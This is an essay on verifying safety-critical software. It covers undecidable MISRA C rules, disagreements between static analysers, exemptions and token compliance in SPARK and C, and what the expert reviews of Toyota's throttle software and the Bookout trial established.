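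An even simpler rule is to give every local variable a value when declaring it. Recent versions of GCC and Clang can do this automatically, and Bagnara and colleagues report that the slowdown is negligible at most. They note that even Linux kernel developers, who care a lot about speed, were seriously considering it. But a starting value may leave the mistake in place even though it removes the undefined behaviour. The faulty version would now send `LEVEL_UNKNOWN` when no sensor was ready, and no check for Rule 9.1 would detect the mistake.

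Bagnara and colleagues looked for stricter substitutes for all 37 undecidable rules and list at least one for 25 of them. For four of these rules, they consider code that breaks the substitute straightforward to fix. For nine more, they think fixing the code would take some care or rewriting. They expect the substitutes for the other 12, including Rule 9.1, to cause programmers real trouble occasionally.

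Some of these rules are undecidable for no good reason. Rule 22.5 forbids a program from looking inside the `FILE` objects that C uses for open files. A tool could find every place where the source code does this, but the rule counts only the places that the program can reach, and reachability is undecidable. The exemption is pointless, because unreachable code breaks Rule 2.1 anyway.

The 12 rules without a substitute include some of the most important, such as those against moving a pointer past the end of its array and overrunning a buffer with C's string functions. Banning arrays and strings would make these rules decidable, but few programmers could work that way.

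Rule 2.2 is even harder to verify than an ordinary undecidable rule. It forbids "dead code", meaning operations that run but could be removed without changing what the program does. Proving compliance would mean considering every combination of operations in the program and showing that removing it would make a difference, which tools, tests and reviewers cannot do. The rule also forbids harmless code, such as adding an offset that is zero in one configuration. Bagnara and colleagues expect that teams will either claim compliance without realising that they can't support the claim, or file a deviation saying that they did their best. They proposed replacing the rule with a more modest directive, but the 2025 edition still lists the rule as required.

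### Comparisons on the same code

There is little public evidence about commercial MISRA checkers. In the most relevant study, TERA-Labs, a research group at a Belgian college, spent 22 months testing eight commercial tools on a sample of rules from the 2004 edition. The researchers gave each tool short pieces of code containing deliberate violations and checked for missed violations and false alarms. PRQA (2012), whose tool won, quotes Marijn Temmerman of TERA-Labs as saying that all the tools claimed comprehensive checking on paper, "but the reality was different". PRQA's announcement gives no scores for the other seven.

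A larger study used real faults, though they were security vulnerabilities rather than MISRA violations. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 programs with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, and the lower figure comes from the most lenient scoring. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. The study used a four-year-old version of one tool, Infer, because newer versions would not run on the system that some of the older programs needed.

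*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) compares several analysers that are all meant to detect buffer overflows and out-of-bounds errors, and reports different results from each. IKOS, the most rigorous of them, missed a memory leak that Clang-tidy found.

Independent researchers may also depend on vendors' goodwill. Lipp and colleagues concealed the name of the commercial tool they tested to protect its maker. According to Runtime Verification's *Toyota ITC Benchmark*, Toyota researchers compared several tools but published results for only three, from two vendors that had given their approval. Runtime Verification then ran its own tool on the same test suite and reported the best score, with no false alarms. A tool can score perfectly on a fixed set of test programs, but no tool can do so on every program if the property is undecidable.

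### Which disagreements are avoidable

Two analysers can both work as intended and still disagree about an undecidable rule, because each uses its own approximation. When they disagree about a decidable rule, such as Rule 15.6, which requires braces around the body of every `if` and loop, the cause is a bug in at least one of them, different settings, or different interpretations of the rule.

Differences in settings explain much of the disagreement between tools. An analyser must be set to the integer sizes that the project's compiler uses, or it will check conversions incorrectly. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares verification tools on C++ programs, points out that some tools check for signed overflow by default and others don't. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), nine popular free tools in their default or standard configurations together found only 8 of 31 planted defects in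 five languages. Several of those tools accept custom rules, but someone has to write them for each project.

Sometimes a tool can't process the code at all. In *The Illusion of Safety*, the verifier ESBMC failed to parse 56.5% of the programs, and it still failed on 26.0% after the researchers edited the source code to make it easier to parse. A comparison that counted those programs as free of faults would be badly misleading.

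The wording of a guideline can also cause disagreement. In the aviation standard DO-178C, "dead code" means code that can't run, whereas in MISRA C it means code that runs but has no effect, so tools that use different definitions will flag different lines. Rule 22.3 forbids a program to open "the same file" for reading and writing at the same time, but two different names may refer to one file, and the C source doesn't show whether they do. MISRA expects tools to interpret some directives differently because those directives can involve subjective judgement.

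Finally, two tools may appear to disagree because they check different properties. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), Frama-C, a tool that proves C code meets its contracts, proved every condition it generated for a vehicle software module. Cppcheck then reported six violations of required MISRA rules in the same module, four of them for missing braces. Both results can be correct because missing braces don't make a proof fail.

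None of these comparisons measures how much of the disagreement comes from undecidability. A team can find out for its own tools by looking first at the decidable rules, where every difference has a fixable cause.

### How SPARK deals with the same limit

GNATprove also faces undecidable problems, but SPARK's designers made as many checks decidable as they could. GNATprove's flow analysis treats uninitialised variables much as a Java compiler does, so it would give a warning for an Ada version of the sensor code. SPARK's rules on aliasing, ownership and side effects likewise replace undecidable checks with stricter, decidable ones.

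Whether arithmetic can overflow, an array index can be out of bounds, or a contract can be violated remains undecidable. For these checks, SPARK relies on programmers to write loop invariants and other annotations, since checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one.

GNATprove shows a "might fail" message for any check its provers can't establish until someone deals with it, so it belongs in the last row of the table above. If it gives no message for a check it has analysed, the check is proved, subject to the assumptions behind the proof. MISRA warns that the absence of a message from a C checker doesn't necessarily mean that the code complies.

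C programmers can write annotations too, but these usually work with only one tool. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill reported in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (2018) that the MISRA C Working Group was developing an annotation language that any tool could use, partly to make static analysis more precise.

### What tool qualification establishes

IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C require teams to qualify their analysis tools in some situations, which means gathering evidence that a tool is fit for a particular use. MISRA has a similar requirement for every project. The enforcement plan must record each tool's version, settings and options, along with evidence that the tool can detect violations of the guidelines it is supposed to check.

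Ideally, the supplier provides that evidence, including test results, a controlled history of changes and a way to tell customers about known faults. MISRA admits that suppliers often don't provide this much. In that case, the team can write its own test files, each violating one guideline, and check that the tool finds every violation. MISRA calls such tests "necessarily limited" but says they establish a basic level of performance.

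These tests can expose a broken or badly configured checker. For a decidable rule, passing a good set of them is fairly strong evidence that the checker works, because a correct tool can find every violation. For an undecidable rule, passing shows only that the tool finds the violations its testers thought of, which tend to be easy to find. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Infer found 79% of the artificial faults in a standard test suite. In their own study, none of the six tools, including Infer, found much more than half of the real faults.

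A sound analyser offers a stronger guarantee. AbsInt advertises "zero false negatives" for *RuleChecker* when it is combined with Astrée, the company's analyser for run-time errors. If that is true for an undecidable rule, the combined tools must raise false alarms on some programs, and qualification doesn't establish how many a team will get on its own code. The qualification evidence also applies to a particular version and configuration, so a team that upgrades the tool or changes its settings has to consider whether the evidence still holds.

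## Exemptions and code that obeys a rule while defeating its purpose

A checker only produces messages, and engineers must decide whether to fix the code or suppress the message and leave the problem in place. Suppression is sometimes the right choice, but some ways of doing it give a reviewer much more information than others.

### Four ways to remove a message

This function calculates an average. A `Natural` in Ada is an integer of 0 or more.

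```ada
function Average (Total, Count : Natural) return Natural is
begin
   return Total / Count;
end Average;
```

GNATprove reports a possible division by zero. The proper fix is usually the precondition `Count > 0`, which makes GNATprove check every caller in SPARK code. A programmer who wants to avoid that work has four other options:

```ada
--  Approved exemption
return Total / Count;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive, "divide by zero",
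                 "Callers pass at least one reading. Reviewed by J. Smith");

--  Code outside the checked region
function Average (Total, Count : Natural) return Natural
  with SPARK_Mode => Off
is ...

--  Unproved assumption
pragma Assume (Count > 0, "Callers pass at least one reading");
return Total / Count;

--  Token compliance
if Count = 0 then
   return 0;
end if;
return Total / Count;
```

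Token compliance here means writing code that satisfies a rule's wording but not its purpose. The last version can't divide by zero, so it passes the check. But if every temperature sensor fails, it returns an average of 0 degrees, which the rest of the program can't distinguish from a real average of 0 degrees.

| Workaround | GNATprove's result for the division | What a reviewer can search for |
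|---|---|---|
| Approved exemption | Justified | The annotation, with its reason |
| Code outside the checked region | None | `SPARK_Mode => Off`, or a missing `On` |
| Unproved assumption | Proved | `pragma Assume` |
| Token compliance | Proved | Nothing |

### Justified checks and assumptions in SPARK

AdaCore provides two labels for a justified check. `False_Positive` means that the check can't fail, and `Intentional` means that it can but the team doesn't consider this a bug. GNATprove treats both labels the same and doesn't check whether the reason given is a good one. The annotation's placement matters more, because an annotation straight after a loop or an `if` statement covers everything inside it and may silence checks that nobody has reviewed.

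A wrong justification also weakens later proof results, just as an unproved check does. If `Average` divided by `Count` a second time, GNATprove would report the second division as proved, even though that result would depend entirely on J. Smith's review.

`pragma Assume` is more powerful, since one assumption can settle many checks. According to GCC's *Pragma Assume*, it is meant for facts about the outside world that cannot be proved from the program. One of AdaCore's examples assumes that a counter of clock ticks stays below the largest `Natural`, because the device never runs for long. At a thousand ticks a second, a 32-bit counter reaches that limit after about 25 days. If the company later sells the device for continuous use, the proof will still succeed even though the assumption may no longer be true.

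An assumption that is never true makes everything after it provable:

```ada
procedure Log_Reading (Count : in out Natural) is
begin
   pragma Assume (Count < 0);    --  never true
   pragma Assert (Count = 7);    --  proved
   pragma Assert (Count = 8);    --  proved
   Count := Count + 1;           --  overflow check proved
end Log_Reading;
```

Jackson, Schanda and Wallenburg (2013), in *Auditing User-Provided Axioms in Software Verification Conditions*, write a verification condition as S ∧ U ∧ H ⇒ C, where S is the tool's built-in axioms, U is the user's axioms, H is what is known at that point in the program, and C is the conclusion. If the statements on the left contradict one another, the left side is false, and an implication with a false left side is true for any C. Here `Count` is at least 0 because of its type and below 0 because of the assumption, so the verification condition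 is true whatever C is.

Nobody would write that assumption on purpose, but two assumptions in different files may each look reasonable and still contradict each other. GNATprove's optional proof warnings can reveal an assumption that is always false.

### Axioms supplied by the user

Older SPARK tools let engineers add their own inference rules to the prover. O'Neill, in *Degrees of trustworthiness*, gives a real example that an engineer wrote to settle one condition in a SPARK project: if |X| ≥ Z and Z ≠ 0, then X ≠ 0. The rule fails when X is 0 and Z is −1. A reviewer found the mistake, and the fix was to require Z > 0. Trying to prove the rule would also have exposed the mistake, but the tools didn't require a proof.

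The effort that proof required helps explain why engineers wrote such rules. Jackson and colleagues report that working out why a condition failed and writing a suitable axiom sometimes took one or two hours, or even days, and that a large project might need hundreds of axioms. They extended the SPARK tools to look for contradictions within single axioms and across the whole set. The tools could also identify axioms that followed from the others or were always true. However, the prover can miss a contradiction, and even a consistent set of axioms can describe the aircraft incorrectly.

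Programmers can get much the same effect in current SPARK by putting `pragma Assume` inside a ghost procedure and stating the assumed fact as the procedure's postcondition. AdaCore recommends this when a program needs the same fact about external code in several places, because reviewers then have only one assumption to check. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* warns that some of GNATprove's other annotations also introduce assumptions that the tool does not verify.

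### Code that GNATprove doesn't analyse

When a programmer marks a body `SPARK_Mode => Off`, GNATprove assumes that the body meets its contract. It also assumes that the body sets all its outputs, uses no global variables that it has not declared, and raises no exception that its contract omits. GNATprove has an option to list some of these assumptions, but it covers only the subprograms that SPARK code calls, not those that call SPARK code.

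A programmer can also exclude code from analysis by leaving it unmarked. AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code* explains that programs are in full Ada by default, and that GNATprove analyses only the parts marked as SPARK.

adacovex (2026), the proof record of a small open-source Ada tool, shows how much this can matter. In September 2026 the project reported 876 checks, all proved and none justified, in 56 analysed units. An audit twelve days earlier had counted 196 units that GNATprove skipped. Many of them read files or started other programs, which the audit put beyond SPARK's reach. But some only handled text and numbers, and the project left several of those out because GNATprove couldn't prove all their checks. One function still had eight unproved checks after a longer run. The project required every check in the analysed code to be proved, so it had an incentive to leave the hardest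 code out of the analysis. The record doesn't show whether people or language models wrote the code, but the incentive would be the same for both.

### Empty and weak contracts

A subprogram with no postcondition gives GNATprove little to prove beyond the absence of run-time errors. A postcondition such as `Post => Average'Result >= 0` adds nothing if the function returns a `Natural`, because a `Natural` is never negative.

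NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, part of the company's development process for vehicle software, lists weakening the postcondition as one remedy for a failed proof, as long as the weaker version is still enough for every caller. This is reasonable, since a postcondition can be stronger than any caller needs. But if no caller depends on the property that matters most for safety, a developer can remove that property from the postcondition and the proof will succeed without it.

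In a subtler case from the adacovex record, the provers ran out of steps on a postcondition that listed the five texts a function could return. The project replaced it with one stating that the result equals `Types.To_String (Level)`, the same call the function makes to produce its result. Callers now have an exact description of the result, but the contract would hold even if `To_String` returned the wrong text.

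### Suppressions, blanket deviations and casts in MISRA C

In C, the usual escape hatch is a comment that tells the checker to ignore a violation. The format depends on the tool:

```c
#define PORT_A (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x40020014U)  /* suppress 11.4: deviation D-07 */
```

This macro gives the program access to a hardware register, and a reviewer can use the number D-07 to find the deviation record. Without a record, the comment hides an unapproved violation. Rozenau reports that the 2025 edition raised Rule 11.4 from advisory to required, with exceptions for two integer types that can hold addresses, so a macro like this one now generally needs a formal deviation.

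A blanket deviation exempts a whole directory or project from a rule for a single reason. Teams are most tempted to write one when they start checking late. Bagnara and colleagues find that projects new to MISRA checking tend to have hundreds or thousands of violations of just two rules, which concern names reserved for the compiler and its library, and writing one record is much quicker than fixing them all. But a reason such as "needed for hardware access" may be true of most files in a directory and false of a calculation in one of them, and the checker won't report violations of the rule in either case.

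Casts, which are explicit type conversions, need no record at all. Rule 10.3 forbids assigning a value to a narrower type:

```c
uint16_t total = 300U;
uint8_t  level;

level = total;             /* Offending: level becomes 44 */
level = (uint8_t)total;    /* Compliant: level becomes 44 */
```

The rule is meant to make programmers notice when a value might not fit in the variable it is assigned to. The cast satisfies the checker because it marks the conversion as deliberate, but an 8-bit variable still can't hold 300. A real fix would test the range first or use a wider variable.

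exida describes how this happened on a three-year automotive project. Seven rules accounted for half of the violations at the start, and all seven were easy to fix. The type rules were much harder to understand, so engineers tried combinations of casts until the code still seemed to work and the tool stopped complaining. Many of the casts were harmless. Others gave incorrect results, because the engineers didn't understand what the conversions did.

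### The single-exit rule

The best-known source of contorted code is the rule that a function should have one `return`, at the end. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 15.5* gives two reasons for it. An early `return` may skip later code by mistake, and makes it harder to see which arguments the function has modified. If a function switches interrupts off at the start and on again at the end, for example, an early `return` leaves them off.

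*MISRA - Why it may make your code worse* (2015), a blog post by a programmer with decades of experience in embedded systems, describes what the rule did to code at several companies. One function checked whether a timer had expired. In condensed form, with different names, it looked like this:

```c
bool timer_expired(uint8_t id)
{
    bool result = false;

    if (id < TIMER_COUNT)
    {
        if (timers[id].interval != 0U)
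        {
            if (time_left(id) <= 0)
            {
                result = true;
            }
            else
            {
                result = false;
            }
        }
        else
        {
            result = false;
        }
    }
    else
    {
        result = false;
    }

    return result;
}
```

The function passed both the company's MISRA checks and its code review. Three of the five assignments to `result` are redundant because the variable is already false, but a reader still has to check them all. In longer functions, an `else` could be hundreds of lines from its `if`. The programmers had added these `else` branches by applying a MISRA rule too widely. The rule requires a final `else` only after an `else if`.

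The blogger prefers early returns:

```c
bool timer_expired(uint8_t id)
{
    if (id >= TIMER_COUNT)
    {
        return false;
    }
    if (timers[id].interval == 0U)
    {
        return false;
    }
    return (time_left(id) <= 0);
}
```

This is much clearer, but the comparison slightly exaggerates the rule's drawbacks. If `time_left` has no side effects, a programmer could join the three tests with `&&` in a single `return` statement, which would be even shorter and have only one exit. When a function has to do something between the tests, that doesn't work, and the rule leads to deep nesting or extra flags.

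Another company avoided the nesting with macros along these lines:

```c
#define EXIT_UNLESS(ok)  if (!(ok)) { goto done; }
```

Each function then had a single `return` and any number of hidden jumps to it, so readers had the same difficulty as with early returns and also had to decipher the macros. The code contained thousands of these jumps, and the company declared it compliant with an "enhanced" MISRA. The code also still used string functions notorious for buffer overflows. One critic selected these bad examples, so they can't establish how common such code was.

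MISRA gradually relaxed the rule. IAR's *MISRAC2004-14.7* lists it as required in the 2004 edition and advisory in 2012, and the 2025 edition disapplies it by default. Rozenau traces the rule to assembly programming, where a jump could lead anywhere, whereas every `return` in C goes back to the caller. The working group kept the rule in the guidelines because some organisations still enforce it. Qt's *MISRA C:2025*, a post from a company that sells a MISRA checker, adds that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage a similar practice, so some projects may have to keep following the rule.

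The 2025 edition also relaxed a related rule about `switch` statements. Programmers previously had to end each clause with `break`, even after a `return`:

```c
case GEAR_PARK:
    return 0U;
    break;      /* can never run */
```

The `break` satisfied one rule and, as unreachable code, broke another. A clause may now end with the `return`.

### Why some exemptions are necessary

Software that controls hardware has to access hardware registers, and a team often can't change the libraries or older code it depends on. Bagnara and colleagues hold that in such cases deviating from the rule is necessary, not just permitted.

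Recorded exemptions also help reviewers with limited time, who can start with the code that relies on someone's judgement instead of the checker's guarantees. Rust's `unsafe` blocks serve a similar purpose. If a manager bans exemptions altogether, the engineers still have to access the hardware register, and they may do it in assembly language, which a C checker doesn't analyse. A ban can also encourage token compliance, which is worse for the reviewer than a recorded deviation because nothing shows where it is.

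### How often engineers use exemptions

Public figures are scarce. The best come from iFACTS, the air traffic control tools written in SPARK. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, a mailing list post, breaks down the 152,927 verification conditions:

| How the team settled the condition | Conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof, no help from users | 151,026 | 98.8% |
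| Automatic proof with lemmas supplied by users | 1,701 | 1.1% |
| Human review alone | 200 | 0.1% |

About one condition in 765 therefore relied on human review alone. The 1,701 depended on lemmas that engineers had either reviewed or proved sound. The rate is low, but it comes from one unusually well-resourced project, was reported by one of SPARK's developers, and doesn't cover code outside SPARK.

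There seems to be no comparable count for MISRA C. exida's account charts the project's size and complexity over three years but doesn't give the number of deviations. Token compliance is even harder to count, since a tool that could recognise it could also report it as a violation.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

NVIDIA requires engineers to give every exemption a written reason and a unique identifier. Its *Unit Verification* then has reviewers search the source code for every assumption, justified check and suppressed warning. They also look for files that nobody has marked as SPARK, which would reveal the kind of omission found in adacovex. For each exemption, a reviewer must be convinced that the tool's message doesn't indicate a bug and that there was no straightforward way to resolve it otherwise. If the reviewer has any doubt about either point, verification fails.

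The process also requires run-time checks in Ada code outside SPARK and runs a second analyser, CodePeer, on it. During testing, the program evaluates each `pragma Assume`, so a false assumption stops the test. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, compilers ignore these pragmas by default, so a false assumption goes unnoticed in a normal build.

Each measure has gaps:

| Countermeasure | What it misses |
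|---|---|
| Banning a construct | Other ways to the same end. adacovex's build allows `SPARK_Mode (Off)` in only two packages, but still accepts code with no mark at all |
| Counting exemptions | Their importance. One assumption may settle hundreds of checks, and a target can push engineers towards token compliance |
| Independent review | Mistakes that the reviewers share with the author, like the signed overflow in MISRA's own sample deviation |
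| Evaluating assumptions during tests | Situations that nobody tested |
| Searching axioms for contradictions | Axioms that are consistent but false, and contradictions too hard for the prover |

None of these measures reliably catches token compliance. Reviewers can catch it only if they know why each rule exists. Bagnara and colleagues group MISRA's guidelines by purpose and suggest a question for programmers to ask about each group. For the group that includes the single-exit rule, the question is "Can I make this code easier to understand?" The timer function with five assignments could plainly have been made easier to understand.

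## What expert reviews of Toyota's throttle software found

A reviewer who can't read every line of a program may count rule violations instead. The best-known counts are for the software that controlled the throttle of the 2005 Toyota Camry. One team checked it against MISRA C for the US government and found 7,134 violations. Another team, working for people suing Toyota, found 81,514. Critics of Toyota have quoted both numbers as signs of dangerous software, but MISRA C doesn't cover most of the defects they considered dangerous.

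### The complaints and NASA's review

From the 2002 model year, the Camry had an electronic throttle instead of a mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. Between 2000 and 2010, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, received 9,698 such complaints about all makes of car, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Complaints increased when the subject was in the news. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to investigate whether the electronics could be responsible.

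The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes four months of work on the main processor's code, about 296,000 lines excluding comments. The engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers it supplied. They ran the GCC compiler with all its warnings on and three static analysers, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno. They also built models of parts of the software and used aiT to calculate worst-case execution times, but it needed manual help with every function they chose.

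NASA's team reported in February 2011 that it had found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself, and that it did not consider the electronics a likely cause of large throttle openings. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), an advocacy firm, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the investigators reached their conclusions.

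### The plaintiffs' experts

In September 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped down a highway exit ramp in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The case went to trial in October 2013 with two software experts on the plaintiffs' side.

Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, was one of the experts who reviewed the code. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, describes how he and three other engineers from his firm had access to the source code in a secure room for about 18 months. They started from NASA's review and also examined the code of the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one. NASA had not received that code. Barr concluded that the throttle software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration, and that its safeguards were inadequate.

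The other expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, testified mainly about Toyota's engineering process. Cummings (2017) points out in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* that Koopman had not seen the source code.

### Two counts of the same program

The exact figure of 81,514 comes from Safety Research & Strategies (2013), which also reports a rule of thumb from Koopman's testimony that three minor bugs and one major bug can be expected for every 30 violations. It would take studies of many programs to show whether violations predict bugs at all, but the two counts are enough to test this rule.

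| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 7,134 | 81,514 |
| Rules checked | 35, of which the code broke 14 | The full set |
| Edition | 2004, judging by the rule numbers | 2004 |
| Checker | A NASA tool for macros and similar directives | Not named in the slides |
| Major bugs according to the rule of thumb | 238 | 2,717 |

NASA checked about a quarter of the guidelines in the 2004 edition of MISRA C, chosen because its tool could handle them, while Barr checked them all. The elevenfold increase in reported violations between the two reviews therefore doesn't mean the code became that much worse.

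The counts may also differ in what they treat as one violation. If a hundred source files include a header file with a faulty line, a checker may report one violation or a hundred. NASA's own figures show how much this matters. Its MISRA table lists seven violations of the rule against unions, a C feature that stores different types of data in the same memory, but elsewhere the appendix reports 156 uses of unions in the same code.

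Three rules account for 98.6% of the 7,134 violations NASA found. They concern macros used in place of functions, the format of macros, and `#undef`, which cancels a macro's definition so that it can be redefined. Breaking these rules can make code harder to read, and a redefined macro can mislead a programmer. But MISRA's own sample deviation uses a macro in place of a function to do a multiplication, and Toyota could have removed nearly all the violations without changing how the car behaved.

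The count also leaves out recursion, a more serious violation of MISRA C. NASA's engineers found recursion in three places in the software while calculating execution times, but the table of violations has no entry for it.

The same code looked good by another measure. Coverity gave 1.41 warnings per thousand lines excluding comments, or 0.74 counting comments. NASA considers a rate near or below one a general sign of a well-managed project. CodeSonar gave far more warnings, hardly any of which matched Coverity's.

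Toyota had never made MISRA C its standard. It told NASA that its own coding rules were older than MISRA's but that its code followed about half of the MISRA rules. Barr found only 11 MISRA rules in Toyota's standard, and the code broke five of them. Code can obey a rule that its developers never adopted, so these figures don't support the claim in the trade article *Toyota's killer firmware* that Toyota "nailed six" of the 127 rules in the 1998 edition. NASA found no violations of 21 of the 35 rules it checked.

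Toyota's failure to follow its own rules is better evidence of poor discipline. NASA found that the code often broke several of them. For example, at least 105 `switch` statements lacked the default case that Toyota required. Barr reported that the code broke at least 32% of Toyota's rules. According to Safety Research & Strategies, Toyota also kept inadequate records of these violations and the reasons for them. Because MISRA accepts documented deviations, the poor records are stronger evidence of poor discipline than either figure.

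### The defects that Barr and Koopman alleged

Barr's main concern was one of the 24 tasks on the main processor, known at the trial as Task X. It calculated how far to open the throttle, ran the cruise control and contained most of the fail-safes. The operating system kept a table with one bit for each task, showing whether it should run. If a software bug or an electrical disturbance flipped the bit for Task X, the task would stop. Another task would keep driving the throttle motor with the last command it had received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect.

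Several safeguards should have dealt with this, but Barr argued that each had gaps. Toyota stored second copies of many variables so that the software could detect corruption, but not of the task table or the throttle command. According to Barr, the memory also lacked hardware error correction, although Toyota had told NASA that the memory had it.

The car also had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting the timer. In Toyota's design, a regular timer interrupt reset the watchdog, even when most tasks had stopped. When engineers working for the plaintiffs stopped each of the 24 tasks in test cars, 15 of the failures went undetected in at least one test, and the watchdog detected only one failure.

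Memory could also be corrupted if the stack, which holds functions' local data, overflowed and overwrote other variables. Toyota had told NASA that the software needed at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes available, or 41%. Barr calculated 94% before allowing for recursion. He said that Toyota had missed calls made through pointers and left out about 350 functions and the space that the operating system needs to switch between tasks.

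MISRA C would have caught only some of this:

| Alleged defect | Would MISRA C have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Recursion | Yes, under Rule 16.2 of the 2004 edition |
| Software ignores error codes from the operating system | Yes, under Rule 16.10 |
| Buffer overflows, invalid pointers and unsafe casts | Some of them, since no tool can find every case |
| More than 11,000 global variables | Only those that don't need to be global |
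| Tasks change shared variables without protection | No, the 2004 edition has no rules for threads |
| Stack estimate too low | No, although the ban on recursion makes a correct estimate easier |
| Very complex functions | No, MISRA C sets no limit |
| No second copy of critical variables, no hardware error correction | No |
| Watchdog can't detect dead tasks | No |
| Throttle control and fail-safes in the same task | No |

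The ban on recursion would have helped even if Toyota's recursion was harmless. Toyota said it had chosen recursion deliberately so that engineers could reuse tested code, and that it could happen only once on any path. NASA traced one function and found that it recursed twice. The tool Toyota used to calculate stack size could not handle recursion, so Toyota had allowed a large margin instead. If its engineers had followed the rule, the tool could have given a firmer limit, although someone would still have had to include the operating system in the calculation.

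SPARK, MISRA C and the Ravenscar Profile do not protect a program against a flipped bit in memory. NASA found cases where tasks of different priorities changed the same variable without blocking interrupts, apparently against Toyota's own rules. In a SPARK program, however, GNATprove would report this as a possible data race.

### How many global variables are too many

A global variable is one that any part of the program can use. Koopman told the jury that the right number "academically is zero", that five or ten would be acceptable in practice, and that 10,000 was unsafe. In reply, Cummings counted the global variables in Ballista, a software project Koopman had led. He found at least 68 in 8,552 lines, a rate of 7,951 per million lines, which is close to the 10,000 per million that Koopman had criticised.

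This is a good argument against a fixed limit of ten, but the comparison understates how heavily Toyota's code used shared global variables. NASA found 11,528 of them in about 564,000 lines, including comments, or about 20 per thousand lines. Ballista, which did not control a car, had eight per thousand.

The total number of variables is a poor measure of risk, because only those used by two or more tasks could cause interference between tasks. NASA's breakdown by task lists 1,479 of these. Toyota said its engineers had checked every access by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check could take 17 to 34 weeks, and found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

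### The verdict

Toyota maintained that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that Barr flatly rejected this in court. Two months earlier, Toyota had asked the judge in a separate federal case to exclude Barr's report, according to *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013).

The jury found Toyota liable for a defective product and awarded $3 million in all. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims, the jurors also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, but not with malice, and they rejected her claim of deceit. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The form had no question about whether software had caused the crash or which defect was to blame, so the verdict doesn't establish Barr's theory or any standard for the number of MISRA violations.

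### What engineers can take from the reviews

The criticisms of Toyota's engineering have better support than the theory of the crash, because some of them came from NASA, which had no stake in the litigation. NASA reported recursion, poorly protected shared data and violations of in-house rules. In 2007, a Toyota programmer had called the engine software "spaghetti-like". In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Raftery (2013) found Barr's case against the code and Toyota's review procedures very convincing.

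Toyota responded to claims of bugs in its software by saying that all software has bugs and only the important ones matter. That is reasonable, but a company needs a way to find the important ones, and Barr reported that Toyota had inadequate code reviews and no bug-tracking system. Cummings considers the plaintiffs' criticisms of software quality, including the MISRA counts, highly subjective. His objection is stronger against the counts than against the criticism that the watchdog can't detect dead tasks.

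### Whether software caused the crash

Barr's explanation of the crash requires that the driver was already braking when Task X died. If the driver pressed or released the brake after the task died, the monitor chip would detect a mismatch within about 200 milliseconds and close the throttle. But in tests for the plaintiffs, if the brake was already on when the task died, the chip did nothing until the driver's foot came fully off the brake pedal.

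Barr therefore proposed that Task X stopped running while Bookout was braking, and that she then pumped the brakes without fully releasing the pedal. Pumping uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman (2014) gives 175 pounds as the average force needed to hold the car against a wide-open throttle without that assistance.

This sequence is possible, but it requires several failures together. A driver who is braking has normally released the accelerator, so the last throttle command should have been small, and something else must have opened the throttle. Barr argued that a single memory corruption could both kill the task and open the throttle. The tests showed how a car behaves after Task X dies, but they did not measure how often this happens on the road.

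Cummings argued in a peer-reviewed IEEE article that Barr's theory was not credible and that the jury had reached the wrong verdict. Neither man is disinterested, because Barr worked for the plaintiffs and Cummings has disclosed that several car manufacturers have since hired his company.

The skid marks are also inconclusive. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that they showed Bookout was braking and that they contributed to the verdict. But Safety Research & Strategies attributes them to the parking brake, which Bookout could have pulled while pressing either pedal. Raftery thought both sides had handled this evidence badly.

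After the verdict, Barr wrote in a post reprinted as Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that his team had found the specific defects NASA could not. He was more cautious in his slides, where he called the death of Task X "more likely than not", the standard of proof in a civil trial, and conceded that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty. The software kept no record of a dead task, and restarting the engine would have restarted Task X, so nobody could check Bookout's car for the failure afterwards.

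## What the cost and defect figures for SPARK and MISRA are worth

Toyota's critics used counts of MISRA violations to argue that its software was bad. SPARK's developers cite figures to argue that SPARK makes software better and cheaper, such as a tenth of the usual errors, a fifth of the usual testing cost, and 0.04 faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Most of these figures come from a handful of projects in the 1990s and early 2000s, and they often look less impressive once you know what was counted and what it was compared with.

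### SHOLIS: 19 person-years of work

The best-documented project is SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for the helicopter and operation, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis, which then owned SPARK, wrote the software for the British Ministry of Defence, whose new standard required formal specification and proof. Some suppliers had called these requirements unrealistic.

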